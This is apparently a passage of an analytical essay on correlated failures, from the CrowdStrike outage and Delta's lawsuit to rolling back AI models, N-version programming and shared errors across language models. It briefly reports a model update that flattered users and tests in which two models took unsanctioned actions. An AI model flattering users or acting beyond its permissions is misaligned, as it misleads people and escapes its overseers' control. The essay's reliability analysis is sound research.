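If Parametrix's estimate of 860 million dollars in losses for the six airlines is right, Delta suffered 58 percent of them and the other five lost an average of about 72 million each. On those numbers, more than 400 million dollars of Delta's loss came from something particular to Delta. The gap is too wide to dismiss, although the comparison is rough because it subtracts Delta's claim for damages from an insurer's early forecast and ignores the size of the airlines.

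Delta's chief executive, Ed Bastian, said that the airline was hit so hard because it relied heavily on both CrowdStrike and Microsoft. OPB's *Delta’s CEO says the CrowdStrike outage cost the airline $500 million* (2024) adds that, on the busiest travel weekend of the summer, the outage disrupted the system that matches pilots and flight attendants to flights. Bastian also said that staff had to reset 40,000 servers by hand, according to TweakTown's *Microsoft responds to Delta's threats over $500 million CrowdStrike outage*.

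CrowdStrike and Microsoft blamed Delta's own systems and decisions. Fortune's *Delta and CrowdStrike clash over $500 million outage blame* (2024) reports that a lawyer for CrowdStrike wrote that the company's liability should be less than $10 million. Microsoft's lawyer wrote that Microsoft employees had offered free help every day from 19 to 23 July and that Delta had turned it down each time. Flying's *Microsoft Also Claims That Delta Denied Assistance During July Outage* quotes a Delta employee's reply that began "All good", sent on 22 July, when the airline cancelled more than 1,100 flights. According to Computer Weekly, Microsoft also claimed that other companies, such as IBM, serviced Delta's crew-tracking system, and that the system did not run on Windows or in Microsoft's cloud.

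Delta replied that it had invested billions of dollars in technology, and CrowdStrike accused Delta of a "misleading narrative", according to Claims Journal's *Delta Rejects CrowdStrike Criticism, Sees $500M Hit From Cyber Outage* (2024). All these statements come from companies preparing for a lawsuit.

Microsoft's point about the crew-tracking system is weaker than it looks, because a program running on other machines can still fail to do its job when the Windows computers that send it information are down. Delta's point about exposure depends on how many machines crashed at each airline, which neither side has established publicly. If Delta had twice as many crashed machines as a rival and the same number of technicians, the repair rule predicts that its recovery would take twice as long and lose four times as many machine-days, even if both airlines were equally competent. If the numbers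 were similar, Delta's preparation, its backup plans or the design of its crew system must explain the slower recovery.

Disruption at airlines also continued after their computers were restored, because the halted flights had left crews and aircraft in the wrong cities.

### Who has paid

Delta sued CrowdStrike in a Georgia court on 25 October 2024, with claims including gross negligence, breach of contract and computer trespass. In May 2025 the judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to proceed. In its report for the quarter that ended on 30 April 2026, CrowdStrike said the two sides were still gathering evidence. Repair records that would show how much of the delay Delta caused may emerge at this stage. The US government has closed its investigation of the airline's breakdown, according to iTnews' *US closes probe into 2024 Delta Air Lines meltdown*, but that does not decide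 the lawsuit.

Passengers have recovered nothing from CrowdStrike in court. A federal judge dismissed their proposed class action in June 2025 because federal law bars state-law claims related to airline services. According to CrowdStrike's quotation of his order, the bar applies even when passengers sue a software company instead of the airline. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2026, and in September a passenger asked the Supreme Court to take the case (Curley, 2026, *Flyer Says Justices Must Hear CrowdStrike Tech-Outage Suit*).

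A suit by investors has also failed. United is in a dispute with its cyber insurer, which claims that third parties have already compensated the airline in full, according to Law360's *United's CrowdStrike Losses Not Covered, Cyber Insurer Says*.

CrowdStrike's own expenses have been small compared with the damage. *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, lists 60.1 million dollars of expenses from the incident and related legal matters in the year to January 2025 and 117.7 million in the year after. With another 18.1 million in the next quarter, the total is about 196 million after expected insurance payments, or less than 4 percent of Parametrix's estimate of the Fortune 500's losses. That total excludes CrowdStrike's lost sales, and Delta could still win a large award. But if most of the harm from a shared fault falls on other people, the maker has too little financial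 reason to prevent it. Felten made a similar argument about buyers who choose a popular product.

### Repairing copies of an AI model

A provider that hosts an AI model avoids the hardest part of CrowdStrike's repair. It can send new requests to an earlier version without visiting any customer, as OpenAI did after the sycophantic update.

| | Who can stop the fault | How each copy recovers | What remains to be repaired |
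|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon sensor | CrowdStrike, but only for machines that did not yet have the file | Someone repairs most crashed machines by hand | Delayed flights, unfinished work and paper records |
| Hosted AI model | The provider | The provider sends requests to an earlier version | Whatever the copies sent, changed, deleted or approved |
| Open-weight AI model | Each operator separately | The operator installs a corrected model or a filter | The same, plus copies whose operators never learn of the fault |

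Rolling back a model does not undo what its copies have already done. A user can throw away a bad draft, and an engineer can reverse a change to a program if there is a record of it. But a sent email stays in the recipient's inbox, and recovering a mistaken payment requires the recipient's cooperation. A central rollback therefore saves manual work at first, but people may still have to find and correct these actions by hand later.

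Finding a faulty model's bad results may be harder than finding crashed computers, which a blue screen identifies at once. Suppose a hosted model does a million tasks a day, and a new version gets one in 1,000 wrong for five days before it is rolled back. That leaves 5,000 bad results among 5 million. An automatic search that catches 90 percent of the bad results and wrongly flags 1 percent of the good ones will flag about 54,000, of which 4,500 are actually bad. At five minutes each, people would need more than 4,500 hours to check the flagged results, and the search would still have missed 500 bad ones.

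Good records make this search much smaller. If the operator knows which version handled each task and which tasks led to actions outside the conversation, staff can start with payments and deletions and leave harmless drafts until last.

The developer of an open-weight model can publish a correction but cannot install it. It may not know who runs the copies, so it cannot warn them all. Repair then resembles the patching that failed before the Slammer worm. Suppose operators run 100,000 faulty copies and replace half of the remaining ones each month. After six months, about 1,600 are left. If a tenth of the copies belong to operators who never hear of the problem, more than 11,000 are left after six months, and the number never falls below 10,000.

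Repairs take even longer when operators have modified their copies. An operator who has trained an open-weight model further for a particular job would lose that training by switching to the corrected original. The operator has to repeat the training on the corrected model and test the result, or add a filter around the faulty one.

Open weights do have an advantage when the fault comes from the provider. No company can push a bad update into a copy that runs on someone else's computers, and that copy keeps running if the developer's servers fail.

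### When people cannot do without the model

A central rollback is only useful if the provider is willing to use it. When OpenAI stopped all use of its research model after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, no customers lost a service, because OpenAI had never released the model. A provider may be less willing to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses use every hour.

Suppose such a model does work worth a million dollars an hour, and a newly found fault causes 50,000 dollars of harm an hour. Stopping the model costs twenty times as much as it saves, so its provider will be tempted to leave it running while engineers look for a repair. If an earlier version without the fault can do the same work with a loss of 2 percent, switching to it costs 20,000 dollars an hour, which is less than the harm it prevents. A tested fallback therefore improves safety by making people more willing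 to withdraw a faulty model.

Users of Anthropic's Claude experienced something like a sudden withdrawal on 2 June 2026, when errors spread across its models, its API and the programming assistant Claude Code. Thoughtworks (2026), a technology consultancy, writes that workflows around the world temporarily stopped and that engineers joked about having to write code themselves again. It adds that Claude had several other outages that year, most notably in March. It says such outages tend to interrupt services including programming help, the sorting of customer requests, and data processing that needs a model to interpret text.

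Thoughtworks gives no figures for hours lost, work delayed or customers harmed. Its account is good evidence that people had built Claude into their daily work, but only weak evidence of how much they depended on it. A halt of a few hours may do little harm if people do other things and catch up the next day.

Researchers could use an outage to measure how much teams depend on Claude Code, by comparing teams that use it with similar teams that don't over the same hours. If the first group's completed changes fell from 100 an hour to 70 while the second group's fell from 100 to 95, the outage would account for a drop of about 25 an hour. If the first group then completed more changes than usual for the next two days, much of that work would have been delayed rather than lost. The hospital study shows that outsiders can sometimes collect such evidence without asking the affected organisations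 for their figures.

Thoughtworks recommends simple substitutes that don't need a model, such as keyword search in place of semantic search. It also suggests having another company host the same model. That would help when one provider's servers fail, but not when the flaw is in the weights. Anthropic's customers on other clouds, for example, escaped the faults in its TPU servers. A different model will give different answers, so switching to one requires continually testing that the system still works with it.

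The people who repair the fault may need the model too. METR's investigators, for example, gave most of the July transcripts to an OpenAI model to read. If engineers rely on a model to understand their own systems, its failure slows the repair as well as their normal work, just as a server crash slows recovery when the recovery keys are stored on that server. Thoughtworks advises companies to keep their teams able to explain their systems without outside AI. In the repair rule, losing that ability lowers c when N is largest.

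### Stopping and going wrong

The June outage and the CrowdStrike crashes were both losses of service, which people notice quickly. A program that calls Claude during an outage receives an error code, and a crashed computer shows a blue screen. A model that gives wrong answers or takes wrong actions produces no such signal. In 2025, Anthropic took more than three weeks to recognise that it was misrouting requests, although customers were complaining.

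A small fault that stays hidden for weeks can do as much harm as a short, total outage. If a service handles a million tasks an hour, a three-hour outage delays 3 million of them, while a fault that spoils one task in 1,000 for three weeks leaves about 504,000 wrong results. The hidden fault does more harm overall if a wrong result is more than about six times as harmful as a delayed one. That is probably not true of a joke or a restaurant suggestion, but a wrong drug dose or payment may be thousands of times as harmful as a delayed one, because people have already acted on it.

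Unlike an outage, scattered errors don't overwhelm everyone on the same morning. Each customer may have only a few to correct, and technicians don't face a queue of 45,000 machines. But scattering also makes the common cause harder to see, because a hospital that finds two wrong entries in its records has no reason to suspect that a thousand other hospitals have found two each.

Operators can prevent some wrong actions by accepting an interruption instead. They can have a copy stop and ask a person before it deletes a file or sends money, or they can disable a feature for everyone at the first sign of a fault. Address randomisation works similarly when it makes an attempted break-in crash the program instead of succeeding. This is worth doing only where the interruption is tolerable. A hospital can switch off a model that might be giving wrong doses if its staff have practised working on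 paper. If it cannot work without the model, it has to weigh the risk of wrong doses against the patients it would be unable to treat.

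## Whether using different models makes failures independent

An operator that depends on an AI model can keep a second model from a different company as a backup. A fault that exists only in the first model's weights will not affect the second, but both may still fail on the same inputs. Engineers encountered this problem with N-version programming, a method they proposed in the late 1970s. Several teams separately write the same program, and the system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer.

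### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The case for multi-version programming assumed that programs written separately would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in their 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote eighteen, all to the same specification. Each program read simulated radar echoes, checked 15 geometrical conditions and decided whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work. Each program then had to pass 200 random tests, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out common faults.

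Knight and Leveson ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted 28th program. Six programs never failed, and on average a program failed on about 700 of the million inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They did so on 1,255, about ten times as many, and on two of those inputs eight programs failed at once. Writing the programs at two universities did not prevent shared faults, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis affected programs from both.

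Voting still reduced failures a great deal. Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* gives an average failure rate for groups of three programs equivalent to 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been about one in a million, so a designer who assumed independence would have underestimated the failure rate nearly fortyfold.

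### Why hard inputs defeat separate authors

One of the shared mistakes concerned three points on a straight line. The angle they form is either zero or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Neither programmer had copied the other, but both missed the 180-degree case because it is easy to overlook.

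A theory by Eckhardt and Lee, which Bishop (1995), in *Review of Software Design Diversity*, summarises, explains why this happens in general. Let θ(x) be the chance that a randomly chosen author's program fails on input x. If two authors work independently, both programs fail on that input with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

Hard inputs therefore raise the rate of joint failure, just as bad days did for copies of one model. Suppose 1 percent of inputs are hard, and each program fails on a tenth of those and on nothing else. Each program then fails on one input in 1,000, and two programs fail together on one in 10,000, which is 100 times the rate if their failures were independent.

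Littlewood and Miller later extended the theory to programs developed by two different methods, A and B:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A]·E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

If the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would. Using two different AI models therefore protects against joint failures to the extent that their training makes different inputs hard for each.

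Bishop adds that the missile problem may have exaggerated the effect. Its specification often combines conditions with a logical OR, so a wrong value for one condition changes the result only if all the others are false. Inputs that reveal an error in one program therefore tend to reveal errors in the others. But a NASA experiment also found dependent failures, even though its problem had little of this structure. In that experiment, voting among groups of three programs cut the average failure rate only fourfold.

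### What the critics said

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading supporter of N-version programming, and three of his former students argued that the experiment had measured the casual work of a class of students. They objected to the small size of the problem, the 200 acceptance tests and the lack of a rigorous development method. They also cited a UCLA study of six flight-control programs in which identical faults were rare.

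Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed much less often than those in the critics' experiments, where the critics had published failure rates. The flight-control study had counted identical faults, but voting breaks down when programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. Its 64-page specification had also prescribed the algorithms, leaving the programmers little room to differ. A NASA group that included one of the critics had also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently, in a study of 20 programs developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended.

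The critics were right that development methods matter. According to Bishop, a later flight-control experiment with stricter development and testing produced far fewer faults overall than Knight and Leveson's, and two similar faults across 12 programs, compared with eight across their 27. But majority voting among groups of three programs still reduced failures only about thirteenfold on average, so the better methods had not made the programs' failures independent.

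Knight and Leveson claimed less than their critics supposed. They limited their result to the one problem they had used and did not call the method useless. They did object to relying on it in systems that need extremely high reliability, such as aircraft controls.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

N-version programming remained rare partly because N versions cost about N times as much as one. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have begun to try it again because language models have made programs much cheaper to write.

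In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Five commercial and open-source agents, running 23 models, wrote 69 programs in three programming languages, and 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. Twenty-seven of those 48 never failed on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

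Twenty-one programs failed, and in 121 of the 210 possible pairs among them, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Changing the agent helped little, since 55 percent of pairs from different agents matched exactly, compared with 65 percent of pairs from the same agent. The usual mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points when the specification was about the smallest circle that encloses them, which is different when the points form a long, flat triangle.

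Voting in threes reduced the mean number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131, which Ron and colleagues take as strong evidence that the method is useful. Much of that gain came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the mean for a single program would have been about 173. None of the accepted programs written by OpenAI's Codex failed, so any one of them would have beaten the average vote of three, but an operator would have needed extensive tests to know to choose Codex.

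*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming-contest problems in five languages, with three styles of prompt. On ordinary tests, 66 percent of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would explain. On tests at the limits of what a problem allowed, such as the largest permitted input, 72 percent did.

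The researchers then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement it would give if failures were independent. Groups of five solutions from mixed models achieved 44 percent of that improvement, and groups of five from a single model achieved 24 percent. Using different models therefore helped, but it did not make failures independent. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, which suggests that giving copies of one model different instructions offers little protection from this kind of error.

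### Models that answer questions

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares over 350 models using their answers to exam questions. On one set of questions, when two models both answered incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. Each question had four choices, so models that erred at random would have agreed only a third of the time.

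Anyone who uses disagreement between two models as a warning will miss the errors on which both give the same wrong answer. Suppose the first model makes 100 errors in 10,000 answers, the second also errs on 50 of those 100 questions, and the two give the same wrong answer on 30 of the 50 (60 percent). Comparing their answers would then reveal 70 of the first model's 100 errors and miss 30.

More capable models may make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) reported this trend using a measure that accounts for how often two accurate models would agree anyway. Nogueira and colleagues found the opposite in programming, where stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. They tested mostly small or older models on one kind of task, so both results may be right. But the evidence is not settled enough to assume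 that the trend holds for every job.

The average similarity between pairs of models also does not determine how often all of them fail at once, for the mathematical reasons given at the start. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured that rate directly on two sets of questions, using 15 models from nine providers, ranging from the most advanced to cheap ones. All 15 were wrong on 16 of 480 questions in the first set and 6 of 200 in the second, about 3 percent each time. If their errors were independent, all 15 would almost never be wrong on the same question.

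In a larger test, 67 models from 21 providers answered 330 mathematics problems, and every model missed the same 17, or 5.2 percent. Chen compared this with a standard statistical model in which all the models share each question's difficulty, but each also has its own random variation. Fitted to the correlations between pairs of models, it predicted that every model would miss 2.1 percent of the problems. The observed rate was about 2.5 times as high, with a plausible range of 1.7 to 3.4. An earlier version of the calculation gave a much larger excess because it used an unsuitable measure of correlation. In the smaller pool, some excess remained even when Chen kept only one model from each provider.

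These counts are small, and mistaken answer keys could account for some of them. If the official answer to a question is wrong, every model that solves it correctly appears to fail. If five of the 17 mathematics problems had wrong answer keys, the rate would fall from 5.2 to 3.6 percent.

The rate of total failure also limits what an operator can gain by combining models. If all the models are wrong on the same 3 percent of questions, no system that picks one of their answers can be right on more than 97 percent. On the first set of questions, the best single model was right 92.3 percent of the time, and a system that always picked a correct answer when any of the 15 models gave one would have reached 96.7 percent. Chen tried four automatic ways of choosing an answer. The best achieved only 9 percent of that improvement, which could easily have been luck.

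### Models that trade

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) compared models' decisions rather than the accuracy of their answers. Seven models each decided how much of a stock to buy or sell in 64 scenarios. The researchers removed the part of each decision that the gap between the stock's price and its true value could explain, then measured how closely the remainder matched between models. More capable pairs matched more closely, while having the same provider made no significant difference. There were only 21 pairs, and each model appeared in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would provide.

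According to Ross and colleagues, averaging over any number of such models could not reduce the variance of this remainder below about half that of a single model. Even an unlimited number of them would be equivalent to only about two independent traders, by the formula for the effective number of copies.

In a simulated market, similar behaviour among AI traders was harmless or even useful when their information was accurate. The more trading the models did, the closer the price stayed to the true value. The researchers then gave every agent the same false commentary that the displayed value was 25 to 30 percent too high. With only AI traders in the market, the average pricing error rose to between five and seven times its usual level. The commentary misled models from both Anthropic and Google. However, each simulated market contained copies of only one model, so these runs do not show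 how much a mixture of models would have reduced the error.

### From mistakes to misconduct

None of these experiments measured whether different models would break their operators' rules at the same time. Exam questions test ability, and models that all struggle with geometry may not all be willing to attack a computer. The false market commentary comes closer because it resembles hostile text that many agents obey, but those agents were misled and weren't trying to deceive anyone.

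In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, both Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol took unsanctioned actions, so buying from two companies would not have removed the tendency. The two models may still misbehave in different situations.

Researchers could measure whether two models fail independently by running both through the same situations many times. Suppose each model misbehaves only in a tenth of the situations, and in half of its runs there, for an overall rate of 5 percent. If the two models have the same risky situations, both misbehave in 2.5 percent of paired runs. If their risky situations are unrelated, the figure is about 0.25 percent, and if they never overlap, it is zero. As with copies of one model, each model's rate across single runs is the same in all three cases.

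### Shared safety methods and shared data

Different models can have the same weakness if companies use the same methods to make them safe. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques for making AI systems behave as intended with seven ways such techniques can fail, to see how far the failures overlap. Where they overlap, the same cause can make several safeguards fail together, as happened with CrowdStrike's checks.

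Suppose a company has three safeguards, each of which misses 10 percent of dangerous actions. If they fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if 5 percent of dangerous actions have some feature that defeats every safeguard, such as a convincing innocent explanation, about 5 percent get past all three, or fifty times as many.

Models from different companies can also share a fault. An OpenAI update made its model flatter users, partly because of training on users' ratings. Another company that relied on such ratings could produce the same fault in a model with different weights. The second model would then be a poor backup for the first, even though the companies had never shared code.

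Shared training data can also make different models fail together. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies this mathematically for programs that sort cases into two classes, and distinguishes errors that come from the data from errors that come from random choices during training. Suppose a group makes up one person in 1,000, and a company trains several models on the same 1,000 randomly chosen records. The records have a 37 percent chance of including nobody from that group, in which case every model may misjudge its members in the same way. Retraining with new random choices cannot supply the missing information, but it can help when the data are adequate and an unlucky random choice caused the error.

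Their proofs concern much simpler systems than language models, but they suggest that it is useful to ask whether each of two suppliers has data on unusual cases that the other lacks.

### Shared computers, and the outages of 3 September 2026

Different models can also fail together because they run on the same equipment. A University of St. Gallen report for Zurich Insurance Group, published in November 2026, distinguishes this from similarity between the models themselves. Moneycab's *Versicherer Zurich warnt in Studie vor KI-Risiken* calls the first concentration risk, where many firms depend on one provider, model or cloud service, and the second correlation risk, where apparently independent models fail for similar reasons. The University of St. Gallen's *AI Resilience* (2026) warns that such failures could spread across entire industries.

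The report draws on 50 interviews, 36 of them with executives at Zurich, which commissioned it, so it is better evidence of what worries an insurer than of how often models fail together. Insurers have good reason to study shared failures, since they depend on their customers not all making claims at once.

A possible example of linked failures occurred on 3 September, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages on the same morning. Walker's *Widespread AI outage underway* (2026) notes that outages of a single service are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down at once. IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* adds that users also reported trouble with Google's Gemini, although Google did not confirm a full outage.

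Each company gave its own explanation. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners", without naming them. If a rival's models were running there, the outages at least partly shared a cause. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the providers had not identified a common cause.

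The coincidence alone does not prove a connection. Suppose each service has one two-hour outage a week at random times. All three would then be down together about once in 45 years. But if outages happen only during the 2,000 busiest hours of the year, when heavy use strains every service and engineers are making changes, all three would be down together about once in two and a half years. People who lose one service may also switch to another and overload it. Each company's records of when the first errors appeared and which data centres they came from could distinguish between these explanations.

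### The case for one algorithm

Brian Hedden and Manish Raghavan of MIT think critics have exaggerated the dangers of uniformity. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, they first consider the fear that one shared hiring algorithm would shut the same people out of every job. They reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, so is the number of people without one. Once the first firm hires its top-ranked candidate, a second firm using the same ranking hires the runner-up.

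An example with three candidates and two firms illustrates this. If the firms share one ranking, there are six possible orders, and a given candidate ends up without a job in two of them. If each firm has its own ranking, there are 36 combinations, and the same candidate is left out in 12, so the chance is one in three either way. A shared algorithm might even make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results depend on only one ranking.

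The argument about exclusion depends on competition for a fixed number of places. If one firm rejects a good candidate, another candidate gets the job, but if a model gives one hospital a wrong drug dose, no other hospital gains a correct one. Hedden and Raghavan's defence therefore does not apply to a mass failure, where the danger comes from many losses happening at once, whoever bears them.

Hedden and Raghavan take a different objection more seriously, which is that several algorithms of equal quality together contain more information than any one of them, so a diverse market can make better choices. The two reply that a single system could combine the algorithms into an ensemble and do at least as well, although they are unsure whether this is practical.

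An ensemble could also protect against some mass failures. Suppose a third of all operators use each of three models, and each model fails completely on one day in 1,000, independently of the others. On average, operators lose 0.1 percent of their work. If they all instead use the majority vote of the three models, the work fails only when at least two models fail on the same day, about three days in a million, but then it fails for everyone. Now suppose that on one day in 10,000, an input makes all three models fail. The ensemble then loses about 0.01 percent of the work, so its advantage shrinks from more than three hundredfold to about tenfold. The ensemble also needs three times the computing, and a bug in the program that counts the votes would affect every operator.

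### What partial diversity is worth

Two versions can be enough if the system can safely stop when they disagree. Knight and Leveson mention Swedish railway controls that turned the signals red if two programs gave different results. An operator could have two models review each large payment and send it to a person unless both approve. The operator would not need to know which model is better. However, this protects only against errors that the models do not share, and it works only where a delay is tolerable.

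The cost of testing is the main argument against using several models for everything. Suppose each model has one latent flaw that shows up in one test in a million, and that a different later event will trigger each model's flaw in all of its copies. Suppose also that harm grows with the square of the number of copies that fail together. In the table, one unit of harm is the harm done when every copy fails at once.

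| Arrangement | Tests | Chance that each flaw escapes | Average harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 3 million | 5 percent | 0.05 |
| Three models, each with a third of the copies | 1 million each | 37 percent | 0.12 |
| Three models, each with a third of the copies | 3 million each | 5 percent | 0.017 |

If operators split a fixed testing budget among three models, the models do more than twice as much harm as one would. If the operators pay to test each model fully, the three do a third as much harm as one. They also do a third as much when the tests cannot reveal the flaw, as with the one in CrowdStrike's sensor, because splitting the budget then lets no additional flaws through.

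Using different models also adds weak points when one failure is enough to cause harm, as Schneier said of mixed networks. If two models can both read the same customer records, an attacker needs to deceive only the more vulnerable one. The risk also depends on how the operator connects the models. If each is unavailable 1 percent of the time, independently, a service that needs both is down about 2 percent of the time, while a service that can use either is down only 0.01 percent of the time. On 3 September the programming tool Cursor had problems even though it offers models from several companies. Its maker attributed the problems to failures of Grok and Claude.

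For the most dangerous failures, operators may never be able to prove that two models are independent enough. Butler and Finelli made this point in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* about separately written programs whose failures must be extremely rare. Aviation regulators have used a limit of one failure in a billion hours. To show with 95 percent confidence that a pair of programs meets that limit, testers would need about 3 billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a joint failure. Testing ten thousand pairs at once would still take 34 years, and the result would hold only for the kinds of input tested.
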